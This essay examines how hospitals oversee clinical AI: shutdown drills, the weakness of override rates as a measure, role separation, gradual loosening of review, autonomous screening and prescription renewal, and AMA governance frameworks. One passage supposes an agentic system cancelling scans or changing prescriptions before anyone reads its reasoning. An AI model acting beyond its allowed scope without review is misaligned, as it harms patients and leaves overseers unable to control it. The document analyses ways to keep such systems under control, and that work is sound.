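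To test the last condition, a practical ability to intervene, a hospital needs a drill in which it switches the system off on an ordinary working day and measures how long the shutdown takes and whether staff can carry on without it. Dennstädt and colleagues advise European hospitals to give overseers both the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to work safely when it is unavailable. A drill can reveal practical obstacles, such as the only person with the password being away. Regular days without the software would also show whether staff are losing skills, as the Polish colonoscopists may have.

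Stopping is harder with agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions by itself. An agent might cancel a scan, change a prescription and write to the patient before anyone reads its reasoning. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* concludes that overseers may need to know what the system has already done, what it is set to do next and what would make it stop or request help. A drill for such a system should therefore interrupt it halfway through a task and have someone find out what it has already changed, such as whether the patient still has a scan booked.

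These tests detect only wrong outputs, so they miss cases where a system accurately ranks options by survival but the patient cares more about staying at home. To catch such cases, "knowledge of the system" has to include what the system is designed to achieve, and someone has to know what the patient wants.

### The trouble with override rates

The rate at which clinicians reject an AI's recommendations is nearly useless by itself as a measure of oversight, though hospitals may be tempted to use it because software can count overrides automatically. In a hypothetical example, two departments each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

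| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors without review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 10 | 90 |

Reviewers in department A removed four fifths of the errors, while those in department B nearly doubled them. A very low rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. Setting a target rate would make matters worse, since staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

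The hospital needs to know which overrides were right, but an override often prevents the test that would show this. If the endocrinologist rejects the flag and orders no biopsy, there will be no laboratory result to show whether the flag was correct. The hospital would have to follow such patients for months or ask an independent specialist to review the scans. It should do the same for a sample of accepted recommendations, because otherwise it won't find out which approvals were wrong.

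The outcome a hospital uses to judge overrides also matters. If it uses survival, overrides that followed a patient's wish to stay at home will look like mistakes unless someone recorded that wish.

### Separate cases for the AI and the doctor

If a doctor's review often makes a good AI's answers worse, one response is to stop having both work on the same case. In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for role separation, in which the AI handles some cases from start to finish and the doctor handles others. The doctor then no longer spends her day confirming AI answers that are nearly always right, and she can't change a correct one to a wrong one.

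*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes semiautonomous software for prostate scans. The software rules out cancer where it can and sends uncertain scans to manual review. Users can also send a scan to a radiologist, for instance because the image is poor, and they document the reason. The design is deliberately cautious about which scans the software may handle without manual review.

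As with deferral, nobody will notice the cancers that the software misses unless radiologists reread a random sample of the scans it clears, and the sample has to be large. Suppose the software clears 10,000 scans, including 20 that show cancer. If radiologists reread 500 of them, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. With 1,500 scans, the chance falls to about 4%. The hospital still avoids 8,500 readings, so this check is worthwhile for a large service. A small clinic that clears 300 scans a year couldn't learn much from its own sample and would have to pool results with others.

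A second drawback affects the doctors. If the software takes all the easy scans, trainees no longer see the cases that used to show them what normal looks like, and experienced radiologists spend the whole day on difficult ones.

### From in the loop to on the loop

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School, wants to reduce review in stages. In a 2025 talk that Penn LDI reported, he argued that keeping a human in the loop wastes effort, doesn't scale and may erode doctors' skills. He also rejected full autonomy. He wants people on the loop, supervising the AI while it does the tasks it is good at. In his view, a hospital has to begin with a human in the loop and improve the system until it can safely loosen control. He named liability as the biggest obstacle, because companies have little reason to invest in the later stages while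 individual clinicians are liable.

Medical Protection (2025) proposes a similar progression for dentists, who would first verify the AI's output, then interpret it, and eventually enable its use as the AI becomes more autonomous.

The main objection, drawn from aviation, is that a supervisor who rarely acts may have to take over at the worst moment, with little recent practice. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, now flying by hand, pulled the plane into a stall. Everyone on board died. The crash is better evidence of how hard it is to take over from a machine than of the danger of overruling one. Penn LDI's report presents it as a case of pilots overruling an autopilot's instruction to level out, which would support Rodman, but the autopilot had already disconnected.

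Rodman's side can reasonably reply that in much of medicine, nobody has to regain control in seconds. A clinic that stops trusting its software for blood pressure reviews can switch it off and book the patients with a doctor the following week. This reply is weaker for intensive care or anaesthesia, and it fails wherever an institution has let its staff forget how to do the work.

Moving from one stage to the next also takes a lot of evidence. Suppose doctors check 250 of an AI's decisions and find no serious mistakes. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in 100,000 decisions. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the doctors would have to check about 3,000 decisions without finding a serious mistake. They would also have to notice any mistakes in the decisions they checked, so an inattentive reviewer at the first stage makes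 the software look ready for the second.

### Software that works alone

Regulators have let software act without a clinician's review for a few narrow tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. In the trial behind that decision, it detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Screening suits autonomous software because the question is always the same and a positive result leads to an eye doctor rather than straight to treatment.

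Utah has gone further by letting software renew prescriptions. According to a resolution published by the AMA, the company Doctronic gained this authority in a pilot project with the state's office for AI policy. The resolution also mentions a bill in the US House of Representatives on whether AI could prescribe drugs. A renewal changes less than a new prescription does, because the patient already takes the drug and a doctor once chose it.

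Some people expect autonomy to spread much further. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a *JAMA* viewpoint predicting that, for the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors with or without AI. The viewpoint expects AI to be ready for this work in real clinics by 2030, in "maybe many" workflows. Its writers include ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, as well as the head of an AI health company and a prominent technology investor, who could profit if the prediction influences policy. Part of the prediction fits the experiments on written cases, but those experiments measured agreement with a correct answer, and many decisions have no correct answer until someone knows what the patient wants.

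The best argument against autonomy in tasks that look routine is that a clinician may notice something outside the task. An eye specialist who examines a patient for diabetic damage may notice an unrelated disease. A doctor who renews a prescription may hear that the tablets make the patient dizzy and that she has stopped going out. Software could renew the right drug at the right dose without anyone finding out that she would rather do without it. A developer could have the software ask about side effects and changed wishes at every renewal and pass any concern to a doctor. The software should also be compared with the care that patients get now, and a rushed doctor who renews prescriptions from a list would miss the same problems. But patients tell a familiar doctor things that they might not type into a form.

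### People in command of the rules

Two proposals from October 2026 focus more on who controls the system than on who checks each case. The World Economic Forum published an article supporting a "human-in-command" model. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* lists its five steps: map where failures can occur, detect uncertainty, apply safeguards according to risk, pass consequential cases to people with the right evidence, and learn from the outcomes.

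Knight, who writes for the company CureIS Healthcare, applies the idea to American insurers, which process more than five billion claims a year. People would set the rules, approve changes to them and judge the exceptions, while software handled the clear cases. The system would also store the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at each decision. Without that record, an insurer may be able to prove that someone approved a denial, but not what information that person saw. CureIS sells data systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that nobody can audit a decision without knowing what it was based on.

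The AMA's framework covers agentic AI that performs clinical work. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, sets out its four topics:

1. **Function.** What task does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. **Evidence and risk.** What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
3. **Authority and oversight.** What may it do, and under what conditions?
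4. **Accountability.** Who answers for the risks and outcomes?

Hospitals should revisit the second and third topics as evidence accumulates because, in the AMA's words, "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". An AI could gain authority as its record improved and lose it after an update or a run of errors. Responsibility would depend on how much each party controlled, knew and could have prevented, which directly addresses the complaint that doctors take the blame for systems they can't inspect.

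The framework calls for "human or institutional" oversight, so a committee that monitors results could apparently replace a doctor who checks each case. According to JUCM, the AMA also holds that AI in patient care should operate under physician oversight. These positions are compatible only if physicians can oversee a system without reviewing every output.

The main weakness of control through rules is that a committee can't set the aims for each patient. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* offers a partial remedy by proposing that patients should be able to decline AI where a reasonable alternative exists, question a recommendation and obtain human review. But to use these rights, a patient would have to know that the software had influenced her treatment and feel well enough to object.

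A separate framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, which TechTarget also describes, makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals and circumstances. Together with institutional control, this comes close to a human in front of the loop. The hospital would test the software and decide what it may do alone, and the doctor would spend the time saved on asking what the patient wants. Neither document requires the hospital to use the time that way, so a manager could fill it with more appointments. The agentic framework isn't binding, and Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes it as part of industry groups' effort to provide guidance in the absence of federal regulation.

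### Where there are too few clinicians

Abulibdeh and colleagues write that many clinicians in poorer countries have so many patients that oversight that depends on constant human availability is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing". Rich hospitals have a milder version of this problem. Sri Adusumalli, a senior information officer at Penn Medicine, told a conference that relying on human vigilance isn't sustainable and that "there are not enough humans", according to *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* in Becker's Hospital Review.

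A calculation using IDx-DR's accuracy illustrates a possible drawback of compulsory review. Suppose a district has 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have eye disease that needs attention, and one visiting specialist who can examine 200 people a year.

| | Specialist must confirm every result | Specialist sees only positive results |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 200 | 1,000 |
| People the specialist examines | 200 | 177 |
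| People with disease found | 20 | 87 |
| People with disease missed or never screened | 80 | 13 |

In the second column, the software correctly flags 87 people and wrongly flags 90, and the specialist has time to see all 177. Requiring her to confirm every result would leave 67 more people with untreated disease, even assuming, as the first column does, that she misses nobody. She still makes the decisions about treatment, but no human reviews the people the software doesn't flag.

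The result reverses if all 1,000 people could see a specialist, because the 13 whom the software missed would be worse off than before. The US Medicare agency's 2026 plan for clinical AI sets a standard of "better than today", according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. By that standard, the same software could be acceptable in the district but not in a city with a good eye hospital.

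Critics can fairly object that this creates a lower standard of care for the poor. The software may also perform worse on people who differ from those in its trials, and a district without specialists is unlikely to have anyone checking for this. If the software detected only 50% of cases there, it would still find more disease than the specialist could alone. But the 50 people it missed might ignore later symptoms because a test had cleared them, which can leave them worse off than if they had never been screened.

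The argument for less review is therefore strongest where local testing is hardest to arrange. Price told Michigan Law that places like Michigan and Harvard can put the most effort into making clinicians and AI work well together. He wants academic centres, policymakers and charities to develop standards that others can use. For the district with one specialist, an outside body could photograph a few hundred local patients, have experts elsewhere read the images and compare their answers with the software's. Those experts would be needed before the launch and after major updates, but not for every patient.
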